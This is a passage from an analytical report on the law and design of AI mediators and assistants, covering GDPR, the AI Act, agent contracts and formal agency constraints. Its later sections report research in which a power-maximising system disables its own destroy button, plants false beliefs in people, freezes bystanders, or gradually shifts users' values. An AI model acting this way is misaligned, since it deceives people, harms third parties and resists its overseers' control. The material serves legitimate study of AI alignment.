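Ben can also request a copy of his data under Article 15. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are personal data about the candidate, so opinions and assessments can count. A record that Ana considers Ben a promising partner is therefore about both of them. Article 15(4) lets the supplier withhold material if a copy would harm someone else's rights, so it could probably hide Ana's name. This would not protect her much if only one colleague could plausibly have asked about him.

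### Sensitive facts and inferences

Article 9 prohibits processing several kinds of sensitive data unless a special exception applies. These include data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnicity and trade union membership. The list does not include debts, which many people are more reluctant to discuss with a colleague than their voting choices.

The list also covers data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish declarations naming their partners. The court held that the names were sensitive data because they could reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone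 else. This comes close to Nissenbaum's view of inferences about health.

Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. If Ben's bank letters show payments to a clinic, a church and a union, a supplier that processes those facts needs his explicit consent or another narrow exception, such as that he has obviously made them public himself. So a mediator with full information about everyone could hardly operate lawfully in the EU today unless everyone involved had explicitly agreed to it.

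Article 9 of the GDPR also restricts warnings about a user's health. Its exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it doesn't cover a distressed but competent adult. The safest course is to obtain explicit consent beforehand. A supplier could ask for it when a user nominates a contact, an option OpenAI offers.

### When a score becomes a decision

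Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

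The judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) makes it less certain that a mediator avoids this article by only recommending and leaving the decision to Ana. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's probability of repaying debts and supplied the figure to lenders. A bank refused a loan to one applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain and erase data. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

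The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would be properly accountable, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, could call its score mere preparation, and the lender that made the formal decision might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

Suppose a recruitment mediator ranks 200 applicants and the employer opens only the first ten files. For the other 190, the ranking probably is the decision, whatever the supplier calls it. If the employer read every file and often departed from the ranking, Article 22 would probably not apply.

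Ben's case is less clear. If the mediator ranks him last because of his debts and Ana never considers him, he loses an opportunity he didn't know about. The preamble's examples of significant effects are automated recruitment and refusals of online credit, and a missed introduction to a colleague may be too minor to count. If it does count, the supplier again can't rely on Ana's consent, because any consent or contract would have to be Ben's.

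### How far may it influence people?

The mediator could respect every data rule and still send Ana the timed message on the evening after she missed a promotion. The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). Each element of the ban has to be present:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The timing might qualify, if the supplier chose it because disappointment weakens people's judgement.
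- The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, either on purpose or in effect. If Ana cannot tell why the message arrived that evening, it might.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made. By the invented figures given earlier, the timed message has this effect on most people like Ana.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. This depends on how the company is likely to do.

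The last element, significant harm, matters most for a mediator intended to help people. Article 5(1)(a) does not forbid such a mediator from manipulating Ana into a company that will very probably prosper. The ban protects her right to make up her own mind only when harm is also likely. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it too requires significant harm. One missed promotion is also unlikely to count as such a situation.

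The Digital Services Act comes closer to protecting the choice itself. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely, even if no harm results. Examples include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

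These rules fit a dating site with browsable profiles better than a private assistant. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and an assistant that writes only to Ana may not meet that definition. The strongest rule against shaping her choices may therefore not apply to the kind of system best placed to shape them. Articles 25 and 27 also exempt small companies, and Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or EU consumer law. Ana would still have some protection, because a supplier that sells to consumers has to avoid unfair commercial practices.

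### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the Council presents it as simplifying the rules while keeping existing protections. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, whose government held the Council presidency, spoke of "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

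The most disputed part is a clause on AI, which the Commission numbered Article 88c. The member states removed it earlier in 2026. Denmark then complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that little real simplification was left for AI. The clause returned under the Irish presidency and is now Article 88bis in the Council's text.

noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the result as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb, the campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the clause makes any use of personal data in the context of AI automatically lawful by presuming that the company's interest prevails. It would need no consent, and it could use data that people entered decades ago, including people who had never been its customers. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to a duty to take technical and organisational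 measures, but noyb points out that both apply already.

The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports another argument from noyb, which seems to me the better one to pursue.

The GDPR permits processing for particular purposes, such as preventing fraud, whereas the new clause would favour one technology whatever it is used for. Personalised advertising that is unlawful without consent today might become lawful because the company uses AI to do it.

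The wording allows a milder reading. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes a September draft under which processing to develop and operate AI "may be carried out for a legitimate interest" in accordance with Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. The clause may therefore merely confirm that an AI company's interest can be legitimate, which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the national regulators, had already accepted case by case in December 2024. Companies would then gain mainly certainty, rather than the presumption noyb sees, which people like Ben would have to overturn.

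For a mediator, the important word in the draft is "operate". Most of the debate is about training, but operating the system includes working out from Ana's mailbox that Ben has debts. If noyb is right, the supplier could do this without asking Ben, who could object only afterwards, and only if he found out. The Council also supports lighter information duties in low-risk situations. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the Commission's version concerns data collected directly from the person, which would not include what Ana's messages reveal about Ben.

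Sensitive data would also become easier to use. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept a proposed exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. The exception would weaken what is now the strongest obstacle to a mediator that reads everything, but how much it helped would depend on those safeguards.

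Reports differ on whether the Council narrowed the definition of personal data. According to noyb, as reported by The Paypers, user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that the definition stays the same and a new Article 25a clarifies when pseudonymised data counts as personal. The same data could be personal for a company that can identify people but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. A mediator gains little from this, because it has to know who Ben is to introduce him to anyone.

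The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present article as a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, and objects to the Commission's plan to abandon the ban. The proposed article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A recruitment mediator could then reject applicants automatically with much less legal risk.

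That change may not survive. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reported in March 2026 that the Council's first compromise draft had dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's October position and mentions no change to Article 22, which is weak evidence that the Council still leaves the article unchanged. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report published on 25 June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

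When the Council adopted its position, Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, as Barczentewicz notes in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should adopt its position in February 2027. Only then can Parliament and the Council negotiate a final text with the Commission. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Germany could have supported that clause but opposed the package, since Rudl attributes its dissatisfaction partly to the cookie rules. The GDPR applies as it stands until a final text takes effect.

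### Britain, California and the privacy regulators

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed its general restriction on significant automated decisions. The Act generally permits these decisions if the company tells people about them, lets people respond and contest them, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply if a manager approved whatever the mediator proposed.

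The Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a company need not weigh the other person's interests. If Ben gives Ana a false statement of his debts to get her money, that may be fraud, and the mediator could rely on crime prevention to warn her. It could not rely on it if Ben had merely kept quiet about debts she never asked about. A warning about someone's health would also need a separate justification under the rules on sensitive data.

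Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed personal agents on 24 November 2026 in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (Malcolm, 2026). Malcolm notes that an agent may gain access to a third party's information, for example by looking through its user's contacts to send invitations. He expects companies to build in privacy from the start and be able to show that they comply. He also acknowledges that agents raise new legal questions, such as how to inform people about permissions that change as the agent works. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

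For now, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority advise consumers to start with an agent's most limited mode, check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and think carefully before sharing information about other people. The advice is sensible, but it makes those people's privacy depend on how careful the user is.

Malcolm adds that the ICO co-sponsored a resolution on agentic AI at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection regulators that met in Brussels from 16 to 18 November. The Italian site LSDI reports that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the lead sponsor, and that the text stresses existing data protection duties and human oversight. The resolution creates no new legal obligations, but it suggests that regulators in many countries will reject the argument that a company is not responsible for data its agent chose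 to collect.

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover systems that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must give notice before using such a system, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Those already using one have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

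These rules would cover a recruitment mediator that rejects applicants on its own. They would probably not cover a suggestion that Ana have coffee with Ben, because Ana makes the decision and because founding a company together doesn't clearly fit the list. The rules apply only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, so many small suppliers are exempt.

### Does an agent's click bind its user?

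Suppose Ana tells her AI assistant to book a meeting room for at most €200, and it books a ballroom for €2,000. Whether she has to pay depends partly on how the law classifies the assistant.

One approach treats the assistant as a tool. The booking is then Ana's own act, as if she had typed the wrong date into a form, and she is bound unless the venue knew or should have known about the mistake. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) takes this view, holding that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. The other approach applies the rules for human agents. Under those rules, the assistant exceeded its authority, so Ana is bound only if she gave the venue reason to believe it was authorized to make the booking.

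The two approaches usually lead to the same result. They agree if the booking came from Ana's account with her card details, because the venue then had good reason to think it was genuine. They also agree if the assistant sends the venue her €200 limit, because the venue then knows that she did not want the ballroom. Sending machine-readable limits like this would protect users better than most legal arguments made afterwards.

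The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, expressly allows two agents to form a contract without their users' knowledge. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, which would let Ana return an unwanted laptop. This right does not cover some services booked for a particular date, including accommodation and catering, so it might not apply to the ballroom booking.

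Courts have also had to decide whose mistake counts when software makes the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading company's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The program had used a fallback price that its programmer set in case market data was missing. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were binding. In assessing mistake, the court looked mainly at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. This approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to an assistant built on a language model, since no programmer chose its response to the situation.

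Companies are also responsible for the advice their own systems give. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

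An assistant's "yes" can form a contract without being valid consent under data protection law. If Ben's assistant says "yes" when Ana's asks for his financial data, the exchange could form a contract, provided Ben appears to have authorised it. But if his assistant only predicted that he would agree to share the data, he has not given valid consent under Article 4(11). Ana might then have a contractual right to data that the supplier cannot lawfully disclose.

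The Commission proposed letting users set their preference about online tracking once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. Rudl reports that the Council rejected this after Germany and France warned of harm to the European economy. The Council prefers to keep the current cookie rules and add to the cases where websites need no consent. So the EU may end up with fewer consent requests but still no general way for a person's own software to answer them.

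### When the platform refuses the agent

A user's permission may not be enough if the agent uses someone else's website. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to block users from a tool that doesn't look at advertisements.

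In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The court held that Amazon would probably fail on the first requirement because Comet shops only at a user's direction, so it was the user, rather than Perplexity, who accessed Amazon.

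The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

An earlier decision by the same court shows that liability can depend on who accesses an account. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked it, but Power got around the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, because its users' permission could not override Facebook's refusal. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's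 key to a safe deposit box but has been banned from the bank for bringing in a shotgun.

An agent that runs on Ana's device and follows her specific instructions therefore seems to have a stronger legal position than a service that logs in from its supplier's computers. The more the agent decides for itself, the harder it becomes to describe its visits as Ana's. A shopping assistant that looks for bargains all night without instructions might be closer to Power Ventures than to Comet as the court described it.

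The August ruling also leaves much unsettled, because it concerned a temporary ban and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. Even without the hacking statute, a platform can try to block agents technically or close the accounts of users who break its terms. If the user is the one accessing the site, she may also be responsible for breaking its rules.

Legislators can settle this in advance. EU payments law already requires banks to let licensed companies start payments from a customer's account if she explicitly consents, even if the bank objects. Britain's 2025 Act lets ministers create similar schemes in other industries that require businesses to share a customer's data with an authorised third party at her request. Such laws give a person the right to choose her own representative but require that representative to meet set standards, a condition the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not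 impose.

### Three powers under four bodies of law

A mediator's legal position changes with the power it uses, as well as with where its participants live.

| Power | EU | UK | California's automated decision rules | Contract, liability and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommend** | Lawful basis for the data behind the advice; ban on harmful manipulation; platform rules where they apply; Article 22 if others rely heavily on a score | Similar data rules; significant automated decisions allowed with safeguards | Apply if the output replaces a human in a listed decision | The supplier may have to pay for careless advice |
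| **Warn** | Lawful basis for disclosing another person's data; a further exception if the data is sensitive | No balancing test for preventing crime or safeguarding vulnerable people | Rarely apply | Duties of confidence, and in some places a duty to warn, as in *Tarasoff* |
| **Act** | Lawful basis for each use of data; Article 22 if the act is a significant decision about someone | As for recommendations; ICO guidance on agents due in spring 2027 | Apply if the agent makes a listed decision alone | The act can bind the user; a platform's right to refuse the agent is unsettled |

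## How can respect for people's agency be written as a formal constraint?

A supplier that wants to protect Ana's choices beyond what the law requires has to turn "respect her agency" into a rule that software can apply. Researchers have proposed rules of three kinds:

| Constraint | What it limits | What it would stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The acts the mediator may perform | Sending Ben a letter that Ana hasn't approved | Years of permitted acts that gradually narrow her life |
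| Protection of options | Losses in what people can bring about | Quietly closing off Ana's other careers | Steering her choice among careers that stay open |
| Limits on influence | Changes in what people want | Making Ana cautious because cautious people are easier to satisfy | Telling Ana about Ben's debts |

### Permission rules

Under a permission rule, a system may do something only if it belongs to a set of acts that the person has authorised. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, develops such rules for assistants that stay with a person all day and often act without waiting for an instruction. In simplified form, the assistant chooses

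b* = the act b in B^φ with the highest V(b),

where B^φ is the set of permitted acts and V(b) is the value of doing b in the present situation. The assistant therefore picks the best permitted act, even if a forbidden one would be better. Waiting and staying silent are always among its choices, and it records a decision to hold back just as it records an action.

A consent gate controls which sources of information the assistant may read, and an action firewall blocks any external action that isn't permitted. Both are fixed mechanisms outside the AI model, because a model that has drifted or been hijacked can't be relied on to enforce these limits.

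In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant with permission to listen hears its user agree to a colleague's request for a revised report by Friday. Friday is already full, so the assistant sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. Its rules forbid unconfirmed messages, so it sends nothing and waits for a pause in the conversation to ask the user to confirm. For Ana, the gate could allow access to her calendar but not her mailbox, and the firewall could hold every message to Ben until she approves it.

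If the checkpoints work, the assistant never performs a forbidden act, however sure it is that Ana would be pleased. A permission rule is therefore just as strict for a mediator with full knowledge. It also applies when one assistant delegates to another, because an assistant can pass on only authority that it has. When several people set hard limits, the assistant may do only what all of them permit. The limits change only through explicit approval, so nothing the assistant learns can loosen them. Because the rule restricts acts instead of ranking outcomes, it avoids the cycle in Sen's paradox.

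### Who sorts acts into categories?

The weak point is that someone has to translate acts in the world into the categories Ana authorised. In Ferreira's example, a user says "take care of my travel". The assistant might turn this into a standing task of booking trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality. If the user meant something else, the assistant can obey all of these rules and still do the wrong thing.

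Even with the right rules, the system has to classify each new act correctly. Suppose Ana permits messages about scheduling but forbids business proposals. Her assistant sends Ben a calendar invitation that reads, "Coffee on Thursday? I keep thinking about what you said about working for yourself." This is a scheduling message in form, but Ben will probably read it as the start of a proposal.

A fixed firewall can check the recipient, the software involved or the amount of money, but not what Ben will infer from a message. A second language model could attempt that, but the firewall would then depend on the kind of learned judgement it was meant to avoid. If that model misclassified one message in 200 and the assistant sent 20 a day, it would make a mistake every ten days on average. Cruder categories are more reliable. "Ask before sending anything to Ben" requires no interpretation, though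 it also delays harmless messages.

The system may also have to interpret the person's behaviour. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, describe an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have refused the drug. A rule that permits reminders but forbids pressing someone who has refused doesn't help until the system knows which of these happened. Ding and colleagues want uncertainty and reversibility to limit what an agent does, along with consent, safety and user control. In this case, that would favour a gentle question over another reminder.

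Permission rules also mainly protect the person who grants permission. Ferreira accepts that a user cannot consent for the colleagues, relatives and visitors whom an assistant sees and hears, and leaves this as an open problem. The framework is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments.

Finally, these rules apply to each act separately. If Ana lets the mediator recommend jobs and book her appointments, it could gradually reduce her alternatives over several years without ever performing a forbidden act. To prevent that, the constraint has to cover her situation as well as the mediator's acts.

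### Empowerment

One way to do this is to measure how much a person can influence what happens to them. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and their later situation:

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here A is the person's action and S′ is the situation that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that situation, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference measures how much the action determines the situation. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions.

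Suppose Ana is in a hallway with four rooms and can always reach the one she picks. Her action determines where she ends up, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is highest when she is equally likely to pick any room, which makes her empowerment log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Her assistant knows that she likes the library best. It leads her there and locks two of the other rooms. She can now reach only two rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Her satisfaction hasn't changed, because she would have gone to the library anyway. An objective based only on her satisfaction therefore wouldn't penalize the assistant for locking the doors, but a constraint against lowering her empowerment would forbid it.

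Because the original definition of empowerment takes a maximum, it counts what Ana could do even if she never does it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a variant called effective empowerment, which is calculated from how people actually behave. If Ana always goes to the library, her actions never vary, so her effective empowerment is zero both before and after the assistant locks the doors.

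A constraint on empowerment can prevent a mediator from quietly closing off Ana's options, even without information about which of them she wants. But it weights all options equally, so locking two cupboards is as bad as locking the kitchen and the exit. The measure also depends on how the designer divides up the world. If every chair in the library counted as a separate destination, adding chairs could raise Ana's empowerment by several bits. And if the designer measures empowerment only a few hours ahead, the constraint may allow actions that close off her options next year.

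The measure also misses most kinds of persuasion. The timed message about the partnership left every career open to Ana, so her empowerment didn't change, even though the timing probably determined her answer.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a more elaborate measure of human power, meaning people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version largely from explicit axioms.

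For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. Their individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If Ana can reach any of four goals with certainty, her power is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment in the hallway. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and her power is zero. The exponent therefore makes a few reliable options worth more than many unreliable ones.

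The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another, so an option that Ana would find too confusing to use adds little to her power. The system also doesn't try to find out which goals she actually has, so it could know much less about her private life than a mediator with full knowledge.

To combine people's power, the metric uses

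P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly it protects those with the least power. Take ξ = 1, and suppose Ana and Ben can each reach four goals. They have 2 bits each, and P is 1. Now suppose the mediator finds a plan that gives Ana 1,024 goals but leaves Ben with two. P falls to 0.997. No gain for Ana, however large, could make up for Ben's loss.

In larger groups, several people's gains can outweigh one person's loss unless ξ is higher. If everyone starts with two reachable goals and ξ is 3, even unlimited gains for seven people cannot compensate for leaving an eighth with only one reachable goal. The metric also covers everyone in the system's model of the world, so unlike the Pareto mediator's guarantee, it would protect Ben even if he had never opted in.

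The metric then combines P over future moments, giving later ones less weight. It penalises inequality over time, so abundant power later only partly makes up for a period of helplessness. It also penalises uncertainty about how much power people will have. The system favours actions that give people more long-term power, but it doesn't always take the one with the highest score, because the metric almost certainly leaves out something important.

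### What a system that maximises human power would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in small mathematical models, one of which concerns how many options the system should offer. Suppose Ana is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the option that serves her goal as any particular wrong one. By their formula, the system should offer her about six options, which gives her 1.1 bits of power. Two options would give her only about 0.6 bits because she could reach few goals, and twenty would give her about the same because she would make too many mistakes. A system that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

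In another model, the system can ask the user to confirm a command before acting. Suppose Ana gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each extra step reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. If the system obeys at once, her capability of getting what she meant is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, this rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it very slightly, because she may also make a mistake when confirming. The system therefore has a reason to ask once before it acts, but not to ask again.

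The system also makes binding commitments about how it will respond, so that people can plan better. The 2025 version of the metric encourages such commitments by assuming that people prepare for the worst action the system hasn't ruled out.

In most versions of another model, the system lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. Ana's right to withdraw consent should include a right to delete her assistant, so a supplier would need a permission rule that overrides the metric in this case.

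Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without proving it, that the system might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. In the founders' game of Chicken, for example, a mediator could tell Ana that Ben will insist, and tell Ben that Ana will. Both would then yield and get 6 each, compared with at most 5.25 each on average from an honest recommender that treats them equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for leaving people with beliefs that differ from its own predictions.

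These results show what the metric rewards when the system's model of the world is correct. Heitzig and Potham leave tests in large environments with real people to later work and call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the approach.

### Helping Ana at Ben's expense

Most earlier work on empowerment considered an assistant and one user, and an assistant that empowers its user can disempower someone else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work. They measure the harm to a bystander as

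D = J(reference) − J(assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments counting less. The first term is what the bystander would have with some reference assistant in the same place. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which increase the user's long-run empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least δ (delta). Let η (eta) measure how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference does, and let ε (epsilon) be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up disempowered. For example, if the assistant takes five extra trade-off actions that each reduce Ben's empowerment by 0.2 bits, he loses 1 bit, which a gain of half a bit elsewhere cannot offset.

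The theorem is nearly a tautology, since Ben loses overall if his losses exceed his gains. But it does identify the cause as how often the assistant makes these trade-offs. A narrow corridor, for example, doesn't disempower anyone unless the assistant blocks it.

Yang and colleagues tested how often disempowerment happens in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal and were given a new one when they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective took the bystander into account. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

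| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the goal-inferring version disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other version assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

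In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Whether this counts as disempowering the bystander depends on what the assistant is compared with. The bystander is worse off than with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant at all.

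The percentages are not forecasts for offices or homes, because they count layouts with any loss, however small, and the simulated bystanders could not complain or change their behaviour. The contrast between objectives is better evidence than any single percentage, because both versions were tested on the same layouts.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. It gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues admit that the data don't determine what the weights should be. Ana might reasonably expect an assistant that she pays for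 to favour her, but Ben never agreed to lose empowerment for her benefit.

### When a system gives people what they want

A mediator can also reduce someone's agency while doing everything that person asks. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers aim to make AI systems do what people intend.
2. People's intentions depend partly on outside influences, and these increasingly include AI systems.
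3. A system can therefore succeed either by serving people's intentions or by changing them into ones that are easier to serve.
4. Unless a loss of agency counts against the system separately, optimisation will eventually favour changing them.

They add that people have no reliable natural defence, because someone can still feel in control after losing control.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that designers have to protect agency as a separate objective. Most people intend to keep their agency, but an AI system can change that intention, so following people's intentions may not preserve it. This seems right as far as it goes. If Ana came to like having her life arranged for her, a system that followed only her current wishes would keep arranging it.

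The fourth step is the weakest, and the simulations only partly support it. In simple environments, programs learned which actions to recommend to simulated people, without lying to or coercing them. Mitelut and colleagues report that small random biases could grow in undesirable ways, and that a system able to affect people's values could change those values drastically even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

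Such a weak influence could matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose other influences push Ana's values by one unit a day in random directions. These pushes partly cancel out, so after n days they have typically moved her values by about √n units. A mediator that always pushes the same way with a tenth of the strength moves her values by n/10 units, so it catches up after 100 days, when both have moved them by 10 units. With a hundredth of the strength, it takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

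But the simulations of changing values assume that the system can change those values. They show that agency loss is possible under that assumption. They don't show that every system that follows people's intentions will cause it, or how quickly it would happen to real people.

Mitelut and colleagues propose fixed limits on how much an AI system may influence people's values. They also want AI systems to increasingly replace people in judging which interactions preserve agency. This second proposal is harder to accept because the mediator would have the final say on whether it had left Ana enough control.

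### Limiting changes in what people want

One way to limit influence is to penalise a system for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues develop this idea for systems that choose what to show people. In simplified form, the system maximises

satisfaction − λ × (distance between the person's later preferences and a baseline),

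where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a mediator scores 6 if it finds Ana work that suits her present wishes. It could score 9 by showing her only cautious careers until she becomes cautious, because secure jobs are easier to find. Suppose also that this would move her preferences 40 points from the baseline. A penalty of 0.1 per point would reduce the 9 to 5, so the mediator would do better by serving her present wishes. But a penalty of 0.05 per point would reduce it only to 7, and the mediator would still do better by changing her. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the mediator will leave her preferences alone. A fixed cap on the distance would be stricter, but it would still depend on measuring her preferences correctly.

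Carroll and colleagues use records of past behaviour to train a model of how people's preferences change, which designers can use to estimate a new recommender's influence before releasing it. In experiments with simulated users, recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged when they kept preference changes within a range considered safe. Real users' preferences are harder to check, because researchers have to infer them from choices that the recommender may already have influenced.

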